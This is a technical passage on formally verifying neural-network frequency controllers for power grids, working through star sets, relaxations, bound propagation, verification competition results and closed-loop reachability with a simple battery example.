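The result, [−0.1, 0.3], contains every command the network can give, but it is twice as wide as the true range of [0, 0.2]. A command of 0.3 would require h₁ to be 1.5, which happens only at 58 Hz, and h₂ to be 0, which happens only at 58.5 Hz and above. Interval arithmetic allows this combination because it treats h₁ and h₂ as independent, although both depend on the same x. The error at the lower end is more worrying, since a command of −0.1 would make the battery charge during a shortage and worsen it.

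Splitting the input set into pieces gives tighter bounds. If the checker treats 58 to 59 Hz and 59 to 60 Hz separately, it gets [0, 0.3] and [0, 0.1], so the false charging command disappears. Lowering the upper bound requires much narrower pieces. With pieces 0.1 Hz wide, it is still 0.22. One measurement needs only 20 pieces of that width, but splitting four measurements into 20 pieces each produces 160,000 boxes.

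### Star sets

A star set keeps the connection between the numbers. Tran, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Safety Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Reinforcement Learning Control*, used star sets to check a learned emergency-braking controller for cars. They define a star by a centre c, some direction vectors v₁ to vₘ, and linear limits on the coefficients a₁ to aₘ. The set contains every point

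c + a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₘvₘ

whose coefficients satisfy the limits. In the example, the input set is the star x = −1 + a, with a between −1 and 1. Its centre is −1 (59 Hz) and its only direction is 1.

Sensor error needs a second coefficient. With a meter error of up to 0.02 Hz, the pair of true deviation and reading is

(−1, −1) + a₁(1, 1) + a₂(0, 0.02)

where a₁ and a₂ both lie between −1 and 1. The first coefficient moves the true frequency and the reading together, and the second moves only the reading. An interval for each would lose the fact that they are never more than 0.02 Hz apart. Linear limits can also cut off the corners of a box, as with the two neighbouring nodes, by limiting combinations of coefficients.

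Weighted sums are easy for stars. To multiply every point by a matrix W and add a constant b, the checker replaces the centre c with Wc + b and each direction v with Wv. The limits on the coefficients don't change, and the new star is exact. In the example, the first layer gives

(p₁, p₂) = (0.5, −0.5) + a(−1, −1)

or p₁ = 0.5 − a and p₂ = −0.5 − a. Both are still written in terms of the same a, so the checker can't combine a p₁ from 58 Hz with a p₂ from 59 Hz.

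### What a ReLU does to a star

The checker handles one ReLU at a time, starting with the smallest and largest value its input takes anywhere in the star. Finding these is a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. There are three cases:

- If the input is never negative, the ReLU changes nothing and the star stays as it is.
- If the input is never positive, the ReLU's output is always zero. The checker sets that coordinate to zero in the centre and in every direction.
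- If the input can be either, the checker cuts the star in two where the input is zero. It leaves the positive part alone and sets the coordinate to zero in the negative part.

Cutting a star only adds a linear limit on the coefficients, so both parts are stars too.

In the example, p₁ can have either sign, and the cut falls at a = 0.5, which is 59.5 Hz. In the part below 59.5 Hz, p₂ can also have either sign, so the checker cuts again at a = −0.5, which is 58.5 Hz. In the part above 59.5 Hz, p₂ is always negative and needs no cut. This leaves three stars:

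| Coefficient a | Frequency | h₁ | h₂ | Command u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to −0.5 | 58 to 58.5 Hz | 0.5 − a | −0.5 − a | 0.2 |
| −0.5 to 0.5 | 58.5 to 59.5 Hz | 0.5 − a | 0 | 0.1 − 0.2a, from 0.2 down to 0 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 59.5 to 60 Hz | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Together the three stars give u in [0, 0.2], which is exactly the set of commands the network can produce. In the first row, the two a-terms cancel, which interval arithmetic cannot detect.

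Since each output star uses the same coefficient as the input, the checker can also work backwards from outputs to inputs. To find when the battery supplies at least 0.1 p.u., it solves 0.1 − 0.2a ≥ 0.1 in the second row and gets a ≤ 0, or 59 Hz and below. The first row gives the frequencies below 58.5 Hz, which are already in that range. When a network violates a limit, the same calculation gives every input that causes the violation, which is more useful for repairing the network than a single bad case.

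The shared coefficients matter even more once the commands go into a model of the grid, because they keep each command linked to the frequency that caused it. Tran and colleagues give this as the main reason their method worked where an older one based on polyhedra did not. The older method lost that link, its errors grew at every step, and it could not prove that the braking system was safe.

### Why splits multiply

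Each uncertain ReLU can double the number of stars, so 20 uncertain ReLUs could in principle produce 2²⁰ stars, or about a million, and 300 could produce about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

Most of these combinations are usually impossible. The example has two uncertain ReLUs but only three stars, because no frequency makes p₂ positive and p₁ negative. Each ReLU in a single layer cuts the input space along one flat boundary, which limits the number of pieces. With 20 ReLUs, there are at most 21 pieces for one measurement and 6,196 for four, far below a million. But later layers cut each of these pieces again, and the count can grow exponentially with depth.

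The difficulty of the check depends on the size of the input set as well as the size of the network. For x between −0.4 and 0, neither ReLU in the example is uncertain, so there is nothing to split. A large network with a tiny input set can therefore be easier to check than a small network with a wide input set.

Tran and colleagues' method can process the stars in parallel, since no star depends on another. More cores therefore speed up the calculation, but they can't offset exponential growth in the number of stars for long.

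### The triangle relaxation

A checker can avoid splitting by accepting a slightly larger set. If a ReLU's input p lies between a negative number L and a positive number M, its graph is flat from L to 0 and then rises to M. The triangle relaxation replaces this bent line with the triangle that has the same three corners. It has three linear conditions:

h ≥ 0

h ≥ p

h ≤ M(p − L) / (M − L)

The third condition uses the straight line joining the two ends of the graph. Every true value of h satisfies all three conditions, so the checker computes an over-approximation of the network's commands.

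For the first ReLU in the example, L = −0.5 and M = 1.5, so the upper line is h₁ ≤ 0.75(p₁ + 0.5), which simplifies to h₁ ≤ −0.75x. For the second, L = −1.5 and M = 0.5, which gives h₂ ≤ −0.25x.

To find the largest u, the checker sets h₁ to its upper line and h₂ to its lowest allowed value. From 60 Hz down to 58.5 Hz, h₂ can be 0, so u is at most −0.15x, which reaches 0.225 at x = −1.5. Below 58.5 Hz, h₂ must be at least −x − 1.5, so the limit on u becomes 0.3 + 0.05x, which falls to 0.2 at 58 Hz. The largest value of u is therefore 0.225.

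u is smallest when h₁ is at its minimum and h₂ is on its upper line. Down to 59.5 Hz, h₁ can be 0, so the lower bound on u is 0.05x, which reaches −0.025 at x = −0.5. Below 59.5 Hz, the minimum value of h₁ increases, which raises the lower bound on u. The triangle relaxation therefore gives u in [−0.025, 0.225].

| Method | Range of u | Sets to track |
|---|---|---|
| Exact splitting | [0, 0.2] | 3 |
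| Triangle relaxation | [−0.025, 0.225] | 1 |
| Interval arithmetic | [−0.1, 0.3] | 1 |

The checker adds one coefficient and the three conditions to the star set for each uncertain ReLU. With 300 uncertain ReLUs, it has one star with 300 extra coefficients instead of up to about 10⁹⁰ stars. But the errors build up from layer to layer, because a wider range at one layer leads to wider triangles at the next.

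Whether the extra width matters depends on the property being checked. If the battery's inverter can deliver 0.25 p.u., the triangle relaxation proves that the network's output never exceeds the inverter's limit, so no splitting is needed. But the relaxation's lower bound of −0.025 can't rule out the battery charging while frequency is low, even though this never happens.

### Mixed-integer programming and bound propagation

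Many tools search directly for the smallest or largest output instead of computing a set of outputs. This is enough to test a limit.

Mixed-integer programming does this exactly. It gives every uncertain ReLU a switch r that is either 0 or 1, and adds four conditions:

h ≥ 0

h ≥ p

h ≤ M × r

h ≤ p − L(1 − r)

When r is 0, the first and third conditions force h to be 0. When r is 1, the second and fourth force h to equal p. A solver searches over the switches and the inputs for the smallest and largest values of u. It usually begins by letting each r take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the four conditions describe exactly the triangle above. So its first answer for the example would be [−0.025, 0.225]. It then fixes switches one at a time until the answer is exact, discarding combinations that can't improve on the best value it has found.

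The limits L and M must be wide enough to include every value p can take, but if they are much too wide, the triangles become large and the search slows down. With L = −10 and M = 10 for the first ReLU, the upper line would allow h₁ to be as large as 5 when p₁ is 0, instead of 0.375. Even with good limits, Su and Zhao describe the method as very slow for large networks, and it has trouble with smooth functions such as the sigmoid, which have no straight pieces to switch between.

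Bound propagation is cheaper and runs well on graphics processors. The best-known tool is α,β-CROWN, developed by a team led from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. Its basic method, CROWN, gives each uncertain ReLU one straight line above and one below. The upper line is the same as in the triangle. The lower line is h ≥ kp, where the slope k is between 0 and 1. CROWN then works backwards from the output and replaces each ReLU with one of its lines, until it has a limit on u that depends only on x. For the smallest u in the example, this gives

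u ≥ 0.2k(−x − 0.5) + 0.05x

The lowest value of the right-hand side is −0.1 both with k = 1, at 60 Hz, and with k = 0, at 58 Hz, which is as loose as interval arithmetic. But with k = 0.25, the terms in x cancel and the limit is −0.025 everywhere, the same as the triangle relaxation. The matching choice for the largest u is a slope of 0.75 on the second ReLU, which gives 0.225. The "α" in the tool's name refers to adjusting these slopes to make the limits as tight as possible.

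The "β" refers to splitting. When the limits are too loose to settle the question, the tool divides an uncertain ReLU into its two cases and computes new limits for each. In the example, one split at 59.5 Hz is enough. Above 59.5 Hz, both ReLUs are off and u is 0. Below it, the first ReLU is fully on and p₂ has a narrower range, so the recomputed limits put u between 0 and 0.2. Exact splitting needed two cuts for the same answer. On larger networks the tool can avoid a very large number of splits, because it splits only where the limits are still too loose.

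The two approaches can also be combined. For smaller networks, α,β-CROWN can pass its limits to a mixed-integer solver, which then starts with tight values of L and M.

### Uses on power-system networks

Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019) describe their framework in *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour* as the first for verifying neural networks in power systems. Each network is a classifier that takes an operating point, such as the output of the generators and the demand at each node, and produces two scores, y₁ for "safe" and y₂ for "unsafe". It classifies the point as safe if y₁ is greater than y₂, and as unsafe otherwise. Some networks predict whether the grid would stay within its limits after losing any one component, and others predict whether it would settle after a small disturbance.

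The check starts from an operating point that the network classifies as safe and lets every input vary by up to ε. Mixed-integer programming then finds the smallest value of y₁ − y₂ in that box. If it is positive, the network classifies every point in the box as safe. If it isn't, the solver has found a point where the classification changes. The change may be correct, because the real boundary between safe and unsafe operation may run through the box, so the point's true classification is computed before it is counted as a mistake.

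They demonstrated the method on test grids with 9, 14 and 162 nodes. To keep the calculation manageable, they tightened the limits on each ReLU and trained networks in which many weights were zero. On the 9-node grid, they also retrained the network on the mistakes the solver had found, which made it more accurate and more robust. The same comparison of scores works for an emergency agent that chooses among discrete actions, since the agent normally takes the action with the highest score. If one action has the highest score for every input in the set, the agent can't choose any other.

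Su and Zhao used α,β-CROWN on a larger grid, a 500-node model based on part of South Carolina. Their network estimates whether the generators would stay synchronised after a severe fault. It takes less than 0.01 seconds, while a conventional simulation takes from several seconds to tens of seconds. An optimiser uses these estimates to choose how much each generator should produce. The verifier then checks whether the network still predicts stability for all demand and renewable output within a set distance of the forecast, and the optimiser can adjust its safety margin in response. Su and Zhao report that the verified plans cost only slightly more. However, the proof covers only the network's estimate, so if the network wrongly classifies an unstable grid as stable throughout that range, the check will still pass.

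The ml4acopf benchmark partly avoids this problem. Researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology and Los Alamos National Laboratory proposed it for the verification competition. Its networks predict the cheapest way to run a grid for a given demand. They also contain the power-flow equations, so the verifier checks how badly a prediction could break the physical limits on lines, generators and voltages. These equations include sines and cosines, which makes the benchmark hard for tools that handle only ReLUs.

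Unlike these networks, Maiti and Dey's agent acts on the grid from moment to moment, so their check also needs a model of how the grid responds.

### How large a network the tools can check

The annual verification competition gives the best comparison of current tools. Each task consists of a network, an input set, a property and a time limit. A tool solves the task if it proves the property or finds a valid counterexample in time. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, which discourages guessing. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that α,β-CROWN came first in the 2025 contest and NNV came fifth. Tran and colleagues implemented their method in NNV, a star-set tool from Vanderbilt University.

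α,β-CROWN and NNV kept their places in the main track in 2026, when 13 tools took part. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks and NNV solved 1,991. The table shows five of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Tasks | Solved by α,β-CROWN | Solved by NNV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSNC-ReLU (stability of a learned drone controller) | 275 | 6 | 80 | 80 | 9 |
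| cersyve (safety of control systems) | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | 12 | 12 | 5 |
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 186 | 177 |
| ml4acopf (power-grid operation) | 4,000 to 680,000 | 22 to 402 | 69 | 68 | 19 |
| VGGNet16 (image recognition) | 138 million | about 150,000 | 18 | 18 | 0 |

The ACAS Xu networks are probably the closest to a small grid controller, each with five inputs and 300 ReLUs in six layers. When researchers first checked these networks in 2017, a task could take from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, α,β-CROWN finished many of the tasks in about two seconds each, and NNV took about 20 seconds. On ml4acopf, α,β-CROWN needed about two seconds for most tasks and about five minutes for the slowest one it solved.

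A network's parameter count is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. On VGGNet16, where the input sets are small changes to a single photograph, α,β-CROWN proved 15 properties in under 30 seconds each and the other three in about 18 minutes each. On the LSNC-ReLU benchmark, which has the smallest networks in the table, NNV found nine counterexamples but proved no properties. Some image networks also remain hard for every tool. On a 2026 benchmark that deliberately includes difficult cases, α,β-CROWN solved only 38 of 60.

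As Kaulen and colleagues describe, NNV first tries sample inputs in search of a counterexample, then uses a loose relaxation, then a tighter one, and splits exactly only if these steps don't settle the question. The latest version, NNV3, can also check graph neural networks, which suit grid data because they follow the grid's connections. It can also check whether a property survives small changes to the network's weights. The same group has released n2v, a Python successor, which solved 1,677 of the 2026 tasks. Both tools also offer a statistical method for large networks. This method gives only a probability that the property holds, so readers of an NNV result need to know which method produced it.

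The tools can be wrong. In 2026 the organisers counted 94 answers from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, as incorrect or missing a valid counterexample. For nnenum, another star-set tool, they counted 58. α,β-CROWN had one, on a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples, and NNV had none. Some errors come from bugs and others from rounding, which can put a result very close to a limit on the wrong side. The organisers hope eventually to require tools to produce a proof that a separate program can check. Until then, running a second tool that works differently is an easy precaution. Vibecheck, the 2026 runner-up, is a strong candidate because it solved 3,108 tasks and had no incorrect answers. A team at Stony Brook University built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

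A single pass through a typical frequency controller, which has a few inputs and at most a few hundred ReLUs, is therefore easily feasible. But a controller that acts every 0.1 seconds makes 100 decisions in ten seconds, and the checker must make a separate pass for each one. At two seconds per pass, the 100 passes take a little over three minutes if the number of sets doesn't grow between steps.

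## Carrying the network's commands through a model of the grid

The battery network from the previous section commands between 0 and 0.2 p.u. of power, but the limit is on frequency. Frequency might recover or collapse with commands in that range, depending on how much power the grid has lost, how much inertia it has and how often the controller acts. The checker therefore runs the commands through a model of the grid to get a new set of frequencies, feeds them back into the network, and repeats this for every control step. The controller and the grid form a closed loop because each one's output is the other's input.

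### The frequency equation

The simplest model treats the whole grid as one machine:

df/dt = (f₀ / 2H) × (u − d)

The left side is the rate at which frequency changes, in hertz per second. On the right, f₀ is the nominal frequency of 60 Hz, u is the power the battery adds, and d is the power the grid has lost, both in p.u. The inertia constant H is the energy stored in the rotating machines at normal speed, divided by their rated power. It is the number of seconds for which the stored energy could supply that power. In Denholm and colleagues' example, H is 4 seconds, so f₀/2H is 7.5, the value used in the earlier battery calculations.

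The formula has a 2 in it because rotational energy is proportional to the square of speed, so a 1% drop in speed releases about 2% of the energy. Strictly, f₀/2H should rise a little as the machines slow down, so at 58 Hz, frequency falls about 3.4% faster than the equation predicts.

The inertia constant H changes from hour to hour with the mix of machines and inverters on the grid. A check that uses a typical value covers only typical hours, so the engineer should use the lowest value the grid could have, or a range of values.

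The equation leaves out governors, the fall in demand as motors slow down, the time an inverter needs to deliver the commanded power, the battery's charge, voltage, relays, and differences in frequency between generators. Governors and slowing motors usually limit a fall in frequency, so a model without them tends to predict a deeper dip than the real one. Leaving out the inverter's delay, however, makes the predicted dip too shallow.

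### The battery network in closed loop

For the example, let H be 5 seconds, so that f₀/2H is 6. The controller reads the frequency every 0.5 seconds and holds its command until the next reading. With x as the frequency minus 60 Hz and x⁺ as its value one step later,

x⁺ = x + 3(u − d)

The grid has lost between 0.10 and 0.15 p.u. of power, and the loss may change within that range at every step. Frequency starts between 58.8 and 59.2 Hz, so x starts between −1.2 and −0.8.

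In this range the network is on its sloping piece, where u = −0.2x − 0.1. Putting that into the step equation gives

x⁺ = 0.4x − 0.3 − 3d

The lowest result, −0.48 − 0.3 − 0.45 = −1.23, comes from the lowest start and the largest loss. The highest, −0.92, comes from the highest start and the smallest loss. The second column of the table repeats this calculation for three steps. The third column uses the same network, grid and losses, but treats x and u as independent ranges.

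| Time | Link between x and u kept | x and u treated as independent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | [−1.2, −0.8] | [−1.2, −0.8] |
| 0.5 s | [−1.23, −0.92] | [−1.47, −0.68] |
| 1.0 s | [−1.242, −0.968] | [−1.812, −0.398] |
| 1.5 s | [−1.247, −0.987] | [−2.262, −0.098] |

If the check keeps the link, x never falls below −1.25, however long the check runs. When x is −1.25 and the loss is 0.15, the next value is −0.5 − 0.3 − 0.45 = −1.25, and any higher x or smaller loss gives a higher result. Frequency therefore stays at or above 58.75 Hz.

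The independent calculation underestimates the lowest possible frequency from the first step. For x between −1.2 and −0.8, the network's commands range from 0.06 to 0.14 p.u. The calculation combines the lowest x with the smallest command and the largest loss: −1.2 + 3(0.06 − 0.15) = −1.47. But the network commands 0.06 only when x is −0.8, and it commands 0.14 when x is −1.2. The calculation repeats this mismatch at every step, and after 1.5 seconds its range extends down to 57.74 Hz. Because that is below the 58 Hz limit, the check could not return "safe" even though the controller is safe in this model.

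When the calculation keeps the link between frequency and command, each step multiplies the set's width by 0.4 and adds 0.15 Hz for the new uncertainty about the loss, so the width settles at 0.25 Hz. Without the link, each step multiplies the width by 1.6 before adding the 0.15 Hz, as long as the set stays on the sloping piece. This happens because the calculation treats the controller's response to frequency as extra uncertainty, although the response actually pulls different starting points together. A steeper response would make the set widen faster.

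Star sets, which describe a set by a centre and weighted directions, keep the link automatically. The starting set is x = −1 + 0.2a, the command is u = 0.1 − 0.04a, and the loss is d = 0.125 + 0.025b, with a and b between −1 and 1. One step gives

x⁺ = −1.075 + 0.08a − 0.075b

Because x and u share the coefficient a, more than half of a's effect cancels. The result ranges from −1.23 to −0.92, as in the table. Each step adds a new coefficient for that step's loss, so a ten-second check of this example ends with 21 coefficients. A grid with uncertain demand at many nodes adds many more per step. To limit the number of coefficients, tools merge small directions into a few larger ones, which makes the set slightly too big and loses some of the links between variables.

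The example is also easy because x stays between −1.5 and −0.5, where neither ReLU switches on or off. The sets in the third column extend past both ends of that range by the second step. A checker that used them would have to split the set at both ReLUs' switching points, although the real frequency never gets near either one.

### More steps and faster controllers

Any excess in the set at one step becomes part of the input to the next. *Review on Set-Theoretic Methods for Safety Verification and Control of Power System* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2020) lists this as a weakness of zonotopes, which are star sets whose coefficients each vary freely between −1 and 1, because the interval arithmetic used with them becomes conservative after many steps. Level-set methods compute the boundary of the reachable set much more accurately, but they divide the state space into a grid of points, and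 the review puts their practical limit at four state variables. That is enough for one generator and a controller but not for a network of ten generators.

A controller that acts more often can be harder to check. Engineers normally prefer frequent action because the controller works with newer measurements, but checking the same period then takes more steps, and each step can add error. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak, 2024) cites work on a learned controller for taxiing aircraft in which raising the control frequency reduced the set of states that the checker could verify as safe.

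The battery example behaves the same way if the link is lost. On the sloping piece, the initial width grows by a factor of about 4.1 over three steps of 0.5 seconds, and by about 5.5 over fifteen steps of 0.1 seconds. If the link is kept, the width shrinks in both cases. The growth therefore comes from the method of calculation, and slowing down a good controller to make it pass would not address the cause.

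Another way to avoid the problem is to assume that the controller acts continuously. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues divide the state space into small cells and replace the network in each cell with a linear formula plus an error range. Standard reachability tools can then analyse the aircraft and the formula together without counting control steps. A neural-network verifier can confirm that the error range is wide enough, though some of these checks were hard for existing verifiers.

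But if the controller acts in steps, modeling it as continuous can hide a violation. If the battery responded continuously, x would never fall below −1.25, or 58.75 Hz. Suppose instead that the battery reads the frequency once per second. Starting from 59.2 Hz, it commands 0.06 p.u. and holds that for the full second while the grid is short by 0.15 p.u. Frequency then falls by 0.54 Hz to 58.66 Hz, below the continuous model's limit.

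Low inertia has a similar effect. With readings every 0.5 seconds but H at 2 seconds instead of 5, frequency can fall to 58.525 Hz after one step. If the loss then alternates between its largest and smallest values at the wrong moments, the low points approach 58.5 Hz. The network is unchanged, but it is too slow for a grid that reacts so quickly.

The set must also cover the time between readings. In the one-machine model, frequency changes linearly while the command and the loss are constant, so its highest and lowest values occur at the control steps. But if the model includes governors or several machines, frequency can dip and recover between two readings. Reachability tools therefore compute a set for each whole interval as well as one for each step.

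### Many generators and the lines between them

A more realistic model gives each generator its own speed. In the standard form, called the swing equation, a generator speeds up when its turbine delivers more power than the grid draws from it, and slows down when the turbine delivers less. A damping term opposes any deviation from normal speed. Another equation describes the governor, which changes the turbine's power with a delay.

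Transmission lines connect these equations. The power flowing through a line depends mainly on the difference in phase angle between its two ends, which is how far the alternating voltage at one end runs ahead of the voltage at the other. When a generator slows down, its angle falls behind and power flows towards it from its neighbours, so they slow down too. Power flows must balance at every node at every instant, so the model combines differential equations for the machines with algebraic equations for the network. The checker's results have to satisfy both.

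The flows depend on sines and cosines of the angles, but star sets and zonotopes handle only linear equations exactly. In *Benchmarks for the Formal Verification of Power Systems*, Althoff (2022) therefore replaces the equations with a linear approximation, bounds the error, and adds that bound to the reachable set as if it were another disturbance. Computing the bound takes most of the time, so Althoff divides the grid into regions and bounds the error in each one separately.

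The larger of Althoff's two grid examples has 30 nodes and six generators, with three state variables per generator. One power station drops out at 0.1 seconds and returns at 0.13 seconds. The computed reachable set later fits back inside the set of starting states, which shows that the generators recover from the fault. The computation took 405 seconds on a laptop. The starting set was small, with each generator's frequency within about 0.016 Hz of 60 Hz.

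The other example has 14 nodes and five generators, and comes closer to checking a frequency band. Renewable output at two nodes rises by an uncertain amount over five seconds, reaching between 0.04 and 0.06 p.u. at each. The check took 207 seconds and confirmed that every generator stayed within 0.25 Hz of 60 Hz and met limits on angle and mechanical power. In both examples, Althoff plotted random simulations next to the reachable sets. The simulations used the same equations, so they check the calculation but not the model's accuracy.

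*Control and Stability of Power Systems using Reachability Analysis* (Elguindy, 2017), a doctoral thesis that Althoff supervised, also splits grids into parts. This made it possible to show that the generators recover in models with more than 100 state variables.

In *Formal verification of grid frequency controllers*, Mohapatra, Perić and Hamacher (2021) computed reachable sets for the IEEE 9-bus system, a small standard test grid with three generators, under bounded uncertainty in the inputs. They compared the sets with simulations that used randomised inputs, and examined how the sets changed with the controller's settings and the amount of uncertainty. A grid operator could use the method, instead of a large number of simulations, to check whether a tuned controller might break a grid rule.

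*Reachability Analysis for Power Systems with Heterogeneous Resources via Jordan Transformation* (Ajeyemi, Colot and colleagues, 2026) is the newest of these studies and by far the fastest. It modifies the 39-node New England test grid to have five conventional generators and five inverters. Four of the inverters are grid-forming, meaning they set their own frequency much as a generator does. The fifth is grid-following, so it measures the grid's frequency and adjusts to it. A linear approximation of the network reduces the grid to 22 state variables.

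The method depends on a change of coordinates that separates the grid's motion into independent parts. For parts that die away without oscillating, the checker tracks a lower and an upper bound. For parts that oscillate, as when two groups of generators swing against each other, it tracks the radius of a circle that contains the motion. It then converts these bounds back into a range for each frequency and power.

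In the first test, demand changed suddenly at two nodes, by an amount known only to within about 10%. Computing the reachable set over six seconds took 0.0956 seconds. Ajeyemi and colleagues' 30 simulations with a much more detailed model, which included the electronics inside the inverters, took 384 seconds. Almost all the simulated paths stayed inside the set. At the grid-following inverter, the simulated frequency left the set for about 0.1 seconds just after the disturbance, because the simplified model assumes that the inverter measures frequency instantly.

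That error is brief and can be explained, but it matters because many of the learned frequency controllers described earlier run in inverters and read the local frequency. Such a controller could receive a reading outside the set for which the network was checked, and the check would not cover its command for that reading.

None of these studies includes a neural controller. The governors in Althoff's model and the inverters in Ajeyemi and colleagues' model follow fixed linear rules, and Mohapatra and colleagues describe a controller that an operator tunes. The methods could still accommodate a neural network. Ajeyemi and colleagues' method accepts any power input between two bounds, so an engineer could enter the range of the network's possible commands as another uncertain input. The result would be valid, but it would treat command and frequency as independent, as in the third column of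 the battery table, and a useful check needs a tool that keeps the two linked.

### Relays and other sudden changes

At 58.75 Hz, the lowest frequency in the battery example, two of the three load-shedding stages in Texas would already have acted. Each stage abruptly changes the equations that describe the grid. *Hybrid dynamical systems modeling of power systems* (Odunlami, Netto and Susuki, 2025) reviews models that handle such events. Its examples include load shedding, microgrids that disconnect from the main grid, and inverters that switch to a different control mode during a fault. An inverter in a protective mode may stop following a learned controller's commands. Models that smooth over these abrupt changes can lead to wrong conclusions about stability and protection.

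A common solution is a hybrid automaton, which consists of a list of modes, each with its own equations, and conditions for jumping between them. For a load-shedding relay, all customers are connected in one mode and some are disconnected in the other.

Jumps at a fixed time are easy to check. In Althoff's 30-node example, the power station drops out at 0.1 seconds whatever the state of the grid, so the equations change for the entire reachable set at once. A relay is harder to check because it acts at a certain frequency, and the reachable set may contain frequencies on both sides of it.

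Suppose that a relay at 58.9 Hz (x = −1.1) disconnects 0.10 p.u. of demand, and that it acts at the start of a control step. The battery example's starting set, from −1.2 to −0.8, then splits in two:

- Below −1.1, the relay acts and the shortfall drops to between 0 and 0.05 p.u. After one step, x is between −0.93 and −0.74.
- Above −1.1, the relay does nothing and the shortfall stays between 0.10 and 0.15 p.u. After one step, x is between −1.19 and −0.92.

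The grids that started with the lower frequency now have the higher one. The checker must follow both sets, and the set without load shedding divides again at the next step because it still extends below −1.1. After ten steps, this one relay can produce 11 sets, one for each step at which it could have acted and one for the case where it never did. With three relay stages at each of several nodes, the number rises much faster.

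Merging the sets keeps their number down but discards the record of which states have already lost demand. The checker must then allow any shortfall from 0 to 0.15 p.u. for every state, which widens the merged set.

### Tools that combine a network with a physical system

Several tools do the whole calculation and keep at least part of the link between state and command. An annual competition, separate from the one for networks alone, compares them. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2026 round, in which four tools attempted 12 benchmarks involving cars, aircraft, spacecraft, robots and pendulums, but no power grids.

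Althoff used CORA, a tool from the Technical University of Munich, for the grid examples. For neural controllers, CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, which can describe curved sets because they allow products and powers of the coefficients. CROWN-Reach combines the bound propagation of α,β-CROWN with Taylor models, which describe the physical system's motion with a polynomial plus an error range. JuliaReach also uses Taylor models for the physical system, but uses zonotopes for the network. The fourth tool, immrax, uses intervals and linear bounds and assumes that the controller acts continuously.

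The table gives the time each of the first three tools took to verify a benchmark. "Unknown" means the tool neither proved the property nor found a violation.

| Benchmark | State variables | Control step, period | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 0.1 s, 5 s | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Robot navigation, standard training | 4 | 0.2 s, 6 s | 412 s | 135 s | not verified |
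| Robot navigation, robust training | 4 | 0.2 s, 6 s | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | 4 | 0.05 s, 1 s | unknown | 67 s | 825 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 0.1 s, 5 s | 33 s | 3,466 s | unknown |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 1 s, 40 s | unknown | no result | unknown |

Adaptive cruise control is probably the closest to a simple frequency controller. A network with five layers of 20 neurons takes five inputs and sets the car's acceleration every 0.1 seconds. The car ahead brakes suddenly, and the tool has to show that the two cars stay a safe distance apart for the next 50 control steps. All four tools did so, and immrax took only 0.12 seconds. Such tools should therefore be able to verify a small controller on a simple grid model.

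The other results are more mixed. For spacecraft docking, simulated paths looked stable, but CORA's reachable set "explodes over time", as Sasaki and colleagues put it. The benchmark is hard partly because its speed limit depends nonlinearly on position. JuliaReach could prove the property only after halving the range of starting velocities. A cart that balances a pole was difficult for most tools, possibly because its controller acts every 0.02 seconds. CORA verified it only for a starting set reduced to 40% of its original size in each dimension.

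When the set grows too much, the usual remedy is to split the starting set. CROWN-Reach divided the quadrotor's starting set into 1,024 pieces. The number of pieces multiplies with every variable split, as it does for the network's inputs, and halving the starting frequency range of each of ten generators already produces 1,024.

Timing assumptions also changed one verdict. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach verified the single-pendulum controller, which updates its command every 0.05 seconds. With continuous control, immrax found a path that violates the same property. Both results are correct because the calculations concern different systems. A grid engineer needs the calculation that matches the controller's real update interval.

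Sasaki and colleagues describe the networks in the competition as fairly simple, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. Most of the frequency controllers described earlier probably fit within those limits. The grid is harder to handle because its models have more state variables than the competition's physical systems, the largest of which has 12. Ajeyemi and colleagues' reduced New England grid has 22, and Althoff's 30-node grid has 18 plus the power network's equations. Linear grid equations should offset some of that difference, because most of the competition's systems are nonlinear.

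### Showing that the model covers the real grid

Everything so far concerns the model, so a claim that the real frequency will stay within the band also needs evidence that the model resembles the real grid. Althoff argues that verifying a model without this resemblance is meaningless, because the result can't be transferred to the real system. This is slightly too harsh, since a check on a rough model can still expose a badly designed controller.

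The model's reachable set must contain everything the real grid could do, but the model doesn't have to predict the grid's behaviour exactly. Roehm, Oehlerking and colleagues formalised this requirement as reachset conformance in *Reachset Conformance Testing of Hybrid Automata*. For every permitted starting state and sequence of inputs, and at every time step, the model's reachable set must contain the real system's. If this condition holds and the model's set never includes a frequency below 58 Hz, the real frequency can't go below 58 Hz either. According to *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024), the condition is necessary and sufficient for transferring safety properties from a model to a real system.

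To test a model for conformance, engineers give it the starting state and inputs of a recorded event, compute the reachable set, and check whether every measurement falls inside it. If one falls outside, they add uncertainty to the model until the set contains every measurement. *Checking and Establishing Reachset Conformance in CORA 2023* (Althoff, 2023) describes how CORA can run this test.

In the battery example, suppose that x was −1.0 in a recorded event, the battery supplied 0.1 p.u. and the grid was short by 0.12 p.u. The model predicts −1.06 after half a second, but the recording shows −1.09. The engineer can add an error term e to the step equation:

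x⁺ = x + 3(u − d) + e, with e between −0.03 and 0.03

An error of 0.03 Hz at every step reduces the lowest possible frequency by only 0.05 Hz in total, from 58.75 Hz to 58.70 Hz, because the battery corrects 60% of any deviation within one step. The calculation gives this result only if it keeps the link between frequency and command.

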